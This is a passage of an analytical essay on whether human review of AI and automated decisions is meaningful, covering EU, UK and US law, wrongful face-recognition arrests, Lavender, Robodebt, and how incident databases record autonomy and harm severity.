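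In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The case involved a lender that had refused somebody a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied scores and that lenders made the decisions. Without this rule, the applicant might be unable to find out how the score was calculated, because the lender might not know and SCHUFA, which did know, would not have to explain it.

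Of the rules discussed here, this one comes closest to regulating de facto autonomy. SCHUFA's score had no formal power over the loan, but the court considered how far it settled the outcome. The court's test, whether the lender draws "strongly" on the score, sets no numerical threshold. The German court that referred the case had found that lenders refused almost every applicant with a poor score. This could mean that they deferred to the score or that they would have refused most of the same people anyway. Comparing applicants just above and just below a lender's cut-off would give better evidence of whether the score changed the decision.

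The Court of Justice also limited secrecy about scores in February 2025. Rijo reports that organisations must explain the procedure and principles they actually applied, and must submit any trade secret claim to a regulator or court instead of refusing to answer.

Article 22 applies now, but its wording may change. The 2017 guidelines treat it as a prohibition rather than a right that people have to invoke, and the European Commission has tried to change that reading. A wider reform of the GDPR is also under way. The Council, which represents the member states, agreed its position on October 21, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Negotiations between the EU institutions come next, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*.

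### The AI Act's postponed duties

The EU's AI Act imposes its main duties on "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in hiring, lending and policing. Article 14, as adopted in 2024, requires companies to design these systems so that people can oversee them and disregard or reverse their output. The people overseeing a system must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article explicitly names, especially when the system gives recommendations for human decisions.

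Awareness alone may not achieve much. In the trial by Qazi and colleagues, physicians scored lower with wrong advice even though they had AI training. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, Article 14 requires two qualified people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, although the law can exempt police forces where this would be disproportionate. A second person adds little if both only compare the same two pictures, as the Fargo detectives apparently did.

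Article 6(3) exempts a system used in a listed field from the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the outcome of decisions. A system may qualify, for example, if it performs a narrow procedural task, prepares material for a human assessment or improves work that a person has already finished. A system can't qualify if it profiles people, that is, uses their personal data to evaluate or predict things about them, as most risk scores and hiring scores do.

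The company that makes a system decides whether it qualifies under Article 6(3), usually before any customer has used it, and may misjudge how much influence the system will have. The ICO noted that many makers of British recruitment tools had not designed or marketed their suitability scores for making decisions, but employers used them that way. The company's assessment would be more convincing if it checked after a year how customers' decisions had changed.

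Neither article has much practical effect yet. Most of the AI Act began to apply on August 2, 2026, but an amending law that took effect a few days earlier postponed the high-risk duties. According to National Law Review, the duties for stand-alone systems used in employment, credit assessment and law enforcement now start on December 2, 2027. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated this October, gives August 2, 2028, for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The delay is partly because the technical standards companies need are late, with only one published by October. A European bank that scores loan applicants therefore has to comply with Article 22 today, but not with Article 14 until December 2027.

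### Meaningful involvement in the United Kingdom

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since rewritten Article 22. Since February 5, 2026, a decision counts as solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 also now lets organisations make most such decisions if they provide safeguards, although stricter rules apply to decisions based on sensitive data such as health records. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance and sets expectations* quotes the ICO describing the new approach as "a right of challenge with safeguards".

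A British employer whose managers rubber-stamp software's rejections is not necessarily breaking the law. It breaks the law if it wrongly treats the managers as a human check and so fails to tell applicants that the decision was automated and let them challenge it. Employers therefore have less reason to pretend that managers make the decision, because they can admit that software does and provide these safeguards.

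The ICO's draft guidance *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (March 2026) explains what makes a reviewer's involvement meaningful. The reviewer should have the discretion and authority to change the decision, understand the system's logic and limitations, and take into account the data behind its output. The review must take place before the decision affects anyone and cover every person, so occasional spot checks are not enough. Organisations should also record how the reviewer was involved.

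In one example from the guidance, a clocking-in system flags an employee for repeated lateness, and a human resources manager reviews the data before deciding to issue a warning. The ICO accepts this as meaningful involvement. The manager can check the times directly, but a reviewer who receives a prediction about someone's future behaviour has nothing so simple to check. This may be why the law requires organisations to consider how far a decision depends on profiling. *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), the equivalent part of the UK's rules on police data, includes the same requirement but covers only decisions with adverse effects.

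Under the British test, a high agreement rate does not by itself make a decision solely automated. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), the regulator was concerned about reviewers who both routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they have genuinely assessed its output.

The Information Commission's guidance on automated decisions is apparently not final. *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report the Commission published in mid-November, still listed it as forthcoming. The Commission replaced the ICO on September 30, according to DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026).

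### Doctors and insurers in the United States

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22, so the rules depend on the field and the state. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates much medical software as a device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that advises clinicians if, among other conditions, they can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not have to rely primarily on it. The exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images, such as the breast-screening tools.

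In its 2022 guidance on this exemption, the FDA warned that automation bias is more likely when software gives a single answer instead of a list of options. It relaxed its position in January 2026, saying it did not intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives one recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate and the other conditions are met. This removes a reason to pad the list with bad options. But someone has to decide that only one option is appropriate, and clinicians may be least likely to question the software when it gets that decision wrong.

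The exemption depends on what clinicians are able to review, so a system can qualify even if doctors never open the sources and reasoning its developer provides.

State insurance laws regulate the person who denies care rather than the software. Since January 2025, California has allowed only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional to deny care as medically unnecessary. Arizona's law, in force since July 2026, also requires an insurer's medical director to review each such denial individually, using independent medical judgement. That requirement would matter in a case like Cigna's. A licensed doctor who signs a batch of denials might appear to satisfy a rule about who decides, but the reported speed of the denials would be strong evidence that nobody had reviewed each one.

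These laws may not help every patient. Federal Medicare law overrode most of the claims against UnitedHealth, and it could also override state rules on Medicare Advantage. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) covers the state and federal protections. Congress is also considering AI legislation.

California has also adopted a broader rule for automated decisions, which applies from January 1, 2027. Under this rule, human involvement requires a person who knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

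### What evidence would satisfy these tests?

The laws mostly describe a proper review without saying how to prove that one took place. The evidence below would help an organisation make its case, but each test could also let some rubber-stamping through:

| Test | Useful evidence | How a rubber stamp might still pass |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, after SCHUFA | Lenders' decisions on either side of the score's cut-off | Lenders override a few scores at random |
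| AI Act, Article 14 | A working override and trained staff with authority to use it | Staff never use the override |
| AI Act, Article 6(3) | Customers' decisions with and without the system | The maker assumes that customers will ignore the output |
| UK meaningful involvement | A record for each person of what the reviewer read and when | The reviewer opens every file and always agrees |
| FDA independent review | Sources and reasoning that a clinician has time to check | The clinician never looks at them |
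| Arizona's individual review | Time spent and records opened for each denial | The doctor reads the file only to justify the denial |

Authority is the easiest of these to prove, because a job description may be enough, but it is also the weakest evidence. A judge has the authority to reject a prosecutor's draft order, yet the trial judge in Hannah Payne's case issued one with invented citations. Evidence about time and access to information is more useful, mainly because it can show that a review could not have happened. A record of overrides shows that reviewers sometimes disagree with the advice, but it is little evidence of good judgement unless someone checks whether the overrides were right.

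None of these tests requires an organisation to measure its error adoption rate. A hospital could give its doctors authority, time, training and full records, document every review, and still act on half of the system's mistakes. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, uses a more demanding definition in its *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025). It calls oversight meaningful only if the human's active involvement improves the quality of the decisions. The Zurich students who made a model's predictions worse by adjusting them would fail that standard, even though they were free to change anything. But the paper expressly avoids interpreting the law, so an organisation can fall short of its definition and still comply with Article 22.

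### Should human oversight count as a safeguard?

Green argues that rules of this kind can do more harm than good. Of the 41 policies Green surveyed, 20 restrict solely automated decisions, and the others stress human discretion or require meaningful human input. Green objects that people cannot reliably do what any of these policies expect of them. The policies therefore give governments false confidence to adopt flawed tools, because a human is supposed to catch the mistakes. They also let vendors and agencies blame frontline staff when something goes wrong.

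Green proposes that before using an algorithm in important decisions, an agency should have to justify it in writing and show evidence that the planned human oversight works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only with approval. Adding human oversight would not make a tool acceptable if it violates fundamental rights or does not suit the task.

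The evidence supports this proposal better than it supports Green's general pessimism about reviewers. Screeners in Allegheny County followed faulty scores less often than correct ones, and the German dermatologists rarely gave up a right answer for a wrong one. Since reviewers' performance varies so much, it makes sense to test each arrangement before relying on it. But an agency can't fully test oversight under real conditions before the service begins, so it would need a limited trial first. Green writes about governments, and a public vote on a private insurer's software would be harder to arrange.

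Crootof and colleagues share much of this criticism but draw a different conclusion. They describe a "MABA-MABA trap", named after old lists of what "men are better at" and what "machines are better at". Policymakers fall into it when they add a human to make up for an algorithm's weaknesses and assume that the strengths of both will simply combine. The combination creates problems of its own, such as automation bias. They therefore want laws to regulate the whole system of people, software and organisation, drawing lessons from railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices. They use the 2021 draft of the AI Act as an example of what to avoid.

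They also point out that the law can encourage organisations to add a human for the wrong reasons, including to escape stricter rules. Article 22 creates this incentive whenever an organisation can avoid it with a minimal review. The British approach weakens the incentive but does not remove it, because an organisation with a convincing human check still doesn't have to provide the safeguards.

A reviewer who catches few errors may still be worth having for accountability and dignity. Someone who loses a job or a benefit may reasonably want a person to hear their side, even if that person usually reaches the same conclusion as the software.

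Human review can also work better after a decision than before it. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* distinguishes human involvement in making a decision from human intervention, a review that the affected person can request afterwards. Someone who challenges a decision can supply facts that the system never had, and the reviewer knows that at least one person thinks the output is wrong. This avoids much of the difficulty of finding rare errors among many correct outputs. But patients appeal few Medicare Advantage denials, and an appeal comes too late for someone who has already spent months in jail. Review on request also helps only people who know that a decision has been made about them, and a rejected job applicant may not know this.

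The case for holding someone responsible is weaker when they had no real chance to catch the mistake. The European Data Protection Supervisor's paper cites the researcher Madeleine Elish, who compares such people to a car's crumple zone because they absorb the blame and protect the technology's reputation. Courts can fairly punish lawyers for citing invented cases, because the lawyers could have looked the cases up. An insurer's doctor with a thousand denials to sign has much less control over the result, and holding that doctor responsible would do little for patients unless the insurer also had to answer for the workload.

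## Does the severity of an incident follow the system's formal autonomy?

A human check on an AI system can reduce how often wrong outputs cause harm without reducing the average severity of the incidents that still occur. It changes that average only if reviewers catch a larger or smaller share of serious errors than of minor ones.

Suppose an advisory system produces 100 wrong outputs. If people acted on them, 90 would each cause 1 unit of harm and the other 10 would each cause 100.

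| Minor errors adopted | Grave errors adopted | Incidents | Total harm | Mean severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (no check) | 100% (no check) | 100 | 1,090 | 10.9 |
| 50% | 50% | 50 | 545 | 10.9 |
| 50% | 10% | 46 | 145 | 3.2 |
| 30% | 90% | 36 | 927 | 25.8 |

Reviewers who miss half of the errors at every level of severity halve the total harm, but the average incident is as severe as it would be with no review. Reviewers who correct most of the trivial errors but few of the grave ones let through the fewest incidents in the table, yet the total harm is almost as great as with no review. An organisation that only counted incidents would rate this second kind of review as the most effective.

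If *r* is the adoption rate for grave errors divided by the rate for minor ones, mean severity here is (90 + 1,000*r*)/(90 + 10*r*). The overall strictness of the check cancels out. Reviewers may check more carefully when more is at stake, which would lower *r*. But they can't always see how grave an error is, as with the AI-drafted message that mistook a child's diabetic emergency for a stomach bug.

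Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, build a similar distinction into a formula:

expected loss = P(failure) × P(harm | failure, automation) × mean severity of the harm

Automation appears only in the middle term. If every failed output that takes effect does harm, that term is the probability that a failed output takes effect, which for an advisory system is the error adoption rate. The model therefore assumes that a human check makes harm less frequent without changing its severity. Srivastava and Sah have not tested this assumption on incident data, and it fails in the last two rows of the table.

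### Face matches labelled as leads

An incident can be severe even when the system involved only gives advice, as police use of face recognition shows. Police rules often say that a match is only a lead. The Orlando police policy, quoted in Right on Crime's *When technology gets it wrong*, says a search result is not "a positive identification of any subject or probable cause for arrest". Yet CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reports that more than a dozen wrongful arrests in recent years have been linked to the technology.

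Police in Florence, Kentucky, had a similar policy, according to a lawsuit by Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom they arrested in 2024 on suspicion of check fraud. Prosecutors dropped the charges a year later, after he showed that he had not been at the bank. On November 6, 2026, a federal judge refused to dismiss his case against a detective. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), the judge held that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The detective denies wrongdoing, and the case has not yet established what he did to check the face recognition match.

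The harm in these cases varied widely, although the software had the same formal autonomy in all of them. *How My Client Alvi Choudhury Was Wrongfully Arrested* (Gould, 2026), written by Choudhury's lawyer, reports that police in Britain released him after the officers who came to interview him saw him in person. Christopher Gatlin, in Missouri, spent more than 16 months in jail before prosecutors dropped the charges, according to an entry in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports.

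The difference lies in what happened after the match, and some of the later checks depended on the match itself. Police often put the person the software found into a photo line-up and ask a witness to choose. The software picked that person for looking like the suspect, and the people in the other photos usually look less similar, so the witness tends to pick the same person. ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests* attributes at least seven wrongful arrests to line-ups of this kind. Robert Dillon, a Florida man accused of trying to lure a child in a city more than 300 miles away, alleges in the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) that his arrest warrant was based partly on such a line-up.

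If two checks each miss 20% of wrong matches and their mistakes are unrelated, together they miss 4%. But if the witness is fooled by exactly the same faces as the detective, together they still miss 20%, and the line-up adds false confidence in those matches without catching any of them.

In the Fargo case, a facial recognition match led to Angela Lipps's detention, but other decisions helped extend it to more than five months. According to her complaint, as described in ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026), the software matched her to the photo on a fake ID that the suspect had used. The complaint also says that Lipps differed from the woman in the bank's surveillance video in build, features and tattoos. If so, the video offered a better check than the ID photo. Lipps spent months in a Tennessee jail while the authorities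 there resolved alleged probation violations from an unrelated case. After her transfer to North Dakota, she could not pay a $100,000 bond.

Stricter rules can reduce the number of such cases. In Detroit, where face recognition led to three wrongful arrests, a 2024 settlement tightened controls, and searches have fallen by 91% since 2023, according to the OECD's *Detroit Police Facial Recognition Misidentifications Lead to Lawsuits and Policy Changes* (2026). Fewer searches should mean fewer wrong matches even if detectives check them no better than before, but the harm to anyone still wrongly arrested is the same.

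### Lavender and twenty seconds of review

The most serious reported case of rubber-stamping is military. In April 2024, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew news site Local Call published interviews in which six Israeli intelligence officers described Lavender, a system used in the war in Gaza. The officers said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that the army knew it was wrong in about 10% of cases. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was a man.

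At 20 seconds per name, one person could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours. Confirming that a target is male would catch very few mistakes, because most men the system had wrongly marked would pass.

The Israeli army denies this account. It said it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict who is one, that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts examine each target independently. The officers were anonymous, and outsiders have no review records that would settle the matter.

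If the officers are right, a system without formal authority to attack anyone helped cause the worst kind of harm, but people still decided much of its severity. The officers said the army allowed strikes on junior militants to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians. The army replied that it assesses the expected civilian harm of each strike individually. A limit like the one the officers described would allow the same number of civilian deaths whether a person or a program had chosen the target.

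### Speed and volume

Formal autonomy can still make incidents worse because it removes the delay of human approval, which limits damage. In August 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital placed orders that nobody had to approve. The firm lost $440 million in the 45 minutes before staff stopped it. If the losses mounted steadily, stopping it after five minutes would have limited them to about $49 million.

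Srivastava and Sah use Knight Capital to illustrate their formula, but the case also shows the weakness of treating severity as fixed. Stopping the software sooner would have reduced the loss. If a trader had needed to approve each order, the software could hardly have placed enough of them to lose $440 million in one morning.

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, shows what happens when automation removes a limit on volume. It was meant to find people who had received too much in welfare benefits:

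1. A computer compared the income people had reported to the benefits agency with their annual income in tax records.
2. If the two differed, the agency sent the person a letter asking for an explanation.
3. If the person did not supply payslips or other evidence, the system spread the annual income evenly over the year and calculated a debt from the average.

If income is averaged over the year, someone who earned A$26,000 in six months of work and then spent six months on benefits would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including while unemployed. In its July 2023 report, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

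Previously, staff had looked into discrepancies themselves, often by contacting employers, and managed about 20,000 reviews a year. According to government figures from the time, the automated process was sending about 20,000 letters a week in late 2016, roughly 50 times the earlier rate. The Federal Court later put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, claimed from about 433,000 people.

On the ladder of automation, the scheme resembled level 6, at which a system goes ahead unless a person vetoes it in time. But the person with the veto was the welfare recipient, who might no longer have payslips from years earlier. The averaging was simple arithmetic and needed no AI. An official who applied it by hand would have calculated the same wrong debt, but automation produced far more of these debts and removed the official who might have phoned an employer first. The commission heard from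 the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after being pursued for debts.

Whether repeated errors count as frequency or severity depends on what is counted as one incident. Robodebt can be counted as 433,000 incidents averaging about A$4,000 each or as a single incident worth A$1.76 billion. The AI Incident Database has one entry for several face recognition arrests across the United States and another for the killings of women whom VioGén had rated at low risk. When a database counts a whole episode as one incident, a small mistake that a system repeats quickly will look like a severe incident.

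A system without formal autonomy can still operate at high volume if enough people act on its output. Police in São Paulo use face recognition on 40,000 cameras to find fugitives and have made thousands of arrests. More than 8% of the people detained were released because of identification errors, according to OECD's *AI Facial Recognition in Sao Paulo Leads to Mistaken Arrests* (2026). Officers still have to make each arrest, but this limits the volume far less than having a detective search for each fugitive would.

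### Stakes and later checks

Systems with high formal autonomy often do little harm in a typical incident. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) rated 96% of the autonomous-vehicle incidents it examined as negligible or minor, and only three as "substantial". According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), American regulators recorded 537 incidents involving automated driving systems in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, most of which damaged property but injured no one. The cars covered more than three times as many miles in 2025, so the rate fell from about 9.4 to 5.4 incidents per million miles.

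Self-driving car crashes and wrong face matches are reported differently, so these records can't establish which technology does less harm. Operators of self-driving cars must report certain crashes to the regulator, including ones that only dent a bumper. Nobody has to report a wrong face match, and those that become public usually led to jail and a lawsuit. Still, the crash data show that a machine acting alone, in a setting where people can die, may cause mostly small losses.

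The decision itself sets the upper limit on harm, whoever approves it. Below that limit, much depends on how soon somebody independent looks at the case and whether they can undo the result. The harm from a mistake can be thought of as

severity = harm per day × days until someone corrects it + harm that nobody can undo

The officers who interviewed Choudhury kept the number of days small, whereas Gatlin waited more than 16 months. If a strike kills the wrong person, the last term accounts for almost all of the severity, and no later check can help.

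Invented legal citations have mostly done modest damage, partly because an opponent or a judge can usually look them up before a ruling. An insurer's wrong denial is more likely to stand because few patients appeal.

Later checks can also disappear without any change to the AI system. If a court stopped looking up citations, or an agency shortened the time for appeals, the same software with the same formal autonomy would cause worse incidents.

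### How incident databases record autonomy and harm

A good way to test whether severity follows formal autonomy would be to compare the two across many incidents. The main public databases make this difficult, because most of them record one much better than the other:

| Source | Autonomy | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database, with CSET's coding | Three levels of human oversight | Whether harm occurred, and what type |
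| MIT's tracker | Not recorded | Severity for 13 types of harm |
| OECD's monitor | Four levels, in some entries | Types of harm |
| Agent Incident Registry | Four levels, from assistant to fully autonomous | Whether real harm occurred |

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, devised a scale of autonomy, which the AI Incident Database explains in its *CSETv1 Charts*. At level 1, a system operates with no human oversight at the time. At level 2, a person watches the system and can override it. At level 3, the system makes suggestions to a human who "actively chooses to proceed". The scale has no level for systems whose suggestions a person merely approves. A system would presumably be coded as level 3 both when a detective relies on its face match and when an officer spends 20 seconds on a target it suggests, though it is debatable how actively either of them chose.

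CSET coded nearly 300 incidents between June 2022 and June 2024, then stopped. It had left assessing the severity and spread of harm to future versions of its framework.

MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, by contrast, rates severity but does not record autonomy. A language model processes the reports in the AI Incident Database and rates each incident from "negligible" to "catastrophic" for 13 types of harm, including physical, financial and psychological harm. The tracker's other categories cover causes, risk areas and the risk levels of the EU's AI Act.

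Even the severity ratings are uncertain. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports that when two experts independently rated ten incidents, their agreement on harm severity was only 0.31, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The ratings also can't be averaged like the units of harm in the first table. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) notes that the labels in an earlier version of the data rank harms but do not establish that the steps between them are equal. A "catastrophic" incident could be ten or a thousand times as bad as one at the level below.

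*Defining AI Agents* (2026) lists the four levels of autonomy that the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, uses in its monitor of news reports. They range from "no-action autonomy", where a system recommends and only a human decides, to "high-action autonomy", where it acts with no human involved. The lowest level covers very different things. In its entry on a man in Singapore charged over an AI-generated picture of a crocodile in a reservoir, the OECD puts the image generator at this level, although it was not advising anyone. The monitor's "severity" field doesn't measure how bad the harm was. In the entry on Choudhury's arrest, *AI Facial Recognition Error Leads to Wrongful Arrest in UK* (2026), the field contains the words "AI incident".

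### The closest thing to a cross-tabulation

Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, come closest to comparing autonomy with harm. They catalogued 487 disclosures, mostly about AI agents and other generative systems. In 336 of these a generative system itself took the action, and the share that caused real harm rises with formal autonomy:

| Type of system | Share with real harm | Share if every type had the same mix of disclosures |
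|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 8% | 42% |
| Copilot that needs approval | 8% | 41% |
| Semi-autonomous | 24% | 34% |
| Fully autonomous | 54% | 45% |

The share in the middle column mainly reflects where the records for each type of system came from, and Kumar and colleagues warn against reading it as strong evidence that autonomy is dangerous. Their catalogue combines events in real use with weaknesses that researchers found or demonstrated. Across the whole catalogue, 179 of the 202 real-world attacks and failures did actual harm, compared with 5 of the 285 research disclosures and demonstrations. Only two records for copilots that need approval were real-world attacks or failures, compared with 33 for fully autonomous systems. Adjusting every type to the same mix of records removes the steady rise, but two records are far too few to make that adjustment reliable.

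The comparison also records only whether harm occurred, not how severe it was. The registry excludes conventional classifiers that rank people or decide who is eligible for something, so it provides little evidence about risk scores.

Another of its fields is more useful here because it describes what happened in the incident rather than how the system was designed. In 36 records a person acted on the AI system's output, and 31 of these (86%) involved real harm, compared with 33% of the 380 records in which the system itself acted. Researchers publish many demonstrations of agents misbehaving but have little reason to publish one of a person following bad advice, so most of the 36 records probably exist because something had already gone wrong. The difference in rates therefore doesn't show that advice is more dangerous than action.

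*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) sorted 695 incidents into low and high autonomy but drew no conclusions from the number in each group, because the counts reflect only incidents that became public. It instead compared what people could still understand, observe, control or repair when a failure arose. This comparison comes closer to describing a system's de facto autonomy than a label of "low" or "high" does.

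### Projecting severity from the type of deployment

Someone planning a new system may want to know how bad its failures are likely to be, and look up past incidents with systems of the same type. If the database records only the design, the answer can be badly wrong. Here is an invented example with 100 incidents for each type:

| | High-stakes incidents | Their mean severity | Low-stakes incidents | Their mean severity | Overall mean |
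|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory | 80 | 50 | 20 | 1 | 40.2 |
| Autonomous | 20 | 60 | 80 | 2 | 13.6 |

Autonomous systems do more harm per incident than advisory systems for both high-stakes and low-stakes decisions, but their overall average is only a third as high because organisations have mostly used them for low-stakes decisions. A hospital that relied on the overall averages might wrongly conclude that removing its doctors' approval would make mistakes less serious. Separating incidents by the stakes of the decision would reveal this reversal, which statisticians call Simpson's paradox.

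Separating cases by stakes is not enough if the advisory group also mixes careful review with rubber-stamping. Allegheny County's screeners, who overrode scores selectively, would be in the same group as the Fargo detectives. An average across both would be a poor forecast for an organisation that knows which kind of review it has. A police force could also use that average to present a face search as low-risk just because a human approves each arrest.

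A more useful record would include several facts about practice. The Fargo arrest shows what they might look like:

| Field | Entry for the Fargo arrest |
|---|---|
| Formal autonomy | None; the software returned a possible match |
| What the reviewer did | Compared appearances, according to court documents |
| Independent evidence before the arrest | Too little for a warrant, according to the complaint |
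| People affected by the same error | One |
| Next check that could have stopped it | The judge who was asked for a warrant |
| Evidence that exposed the error | Bank records |
| Time from arrest to release | More than five months |
| Harm that nobody can undo | Months in jail; the complaint also lists the loss of her home and car |

The AI Incident Database already contains some information about how people use AI systems in practice. For example, its automated classifier added the label "overreliance and unsafe use" to one entry on face recognition arrests.

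Coders will often have to leave some of these fields blank. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, explain that the database records public allegations without ruling on whether they are true. News reports rarely include how long a reviewer looked at a file. The organisations involved could disclose this, but seldom do. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, compared 1,901 incidents with companies' filings to the American securities regulator and found that the companies had reported only 33 of them.

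Their coding rules handle the gaps sensibly. Every label needs a supporting quotation from the source, and coders must enter "unknown" when there is none. Under this rule, coders could not assume that a person had reviewed the output just because the system was designed to require it. Regulators could fill more of the gaps, because the EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents with high-risk systems to the authorities, though not to the public. If companies also had to report how long the reviewer had spent and what they had looked at besides the output, regulators would have information that newspapers usually can't get.
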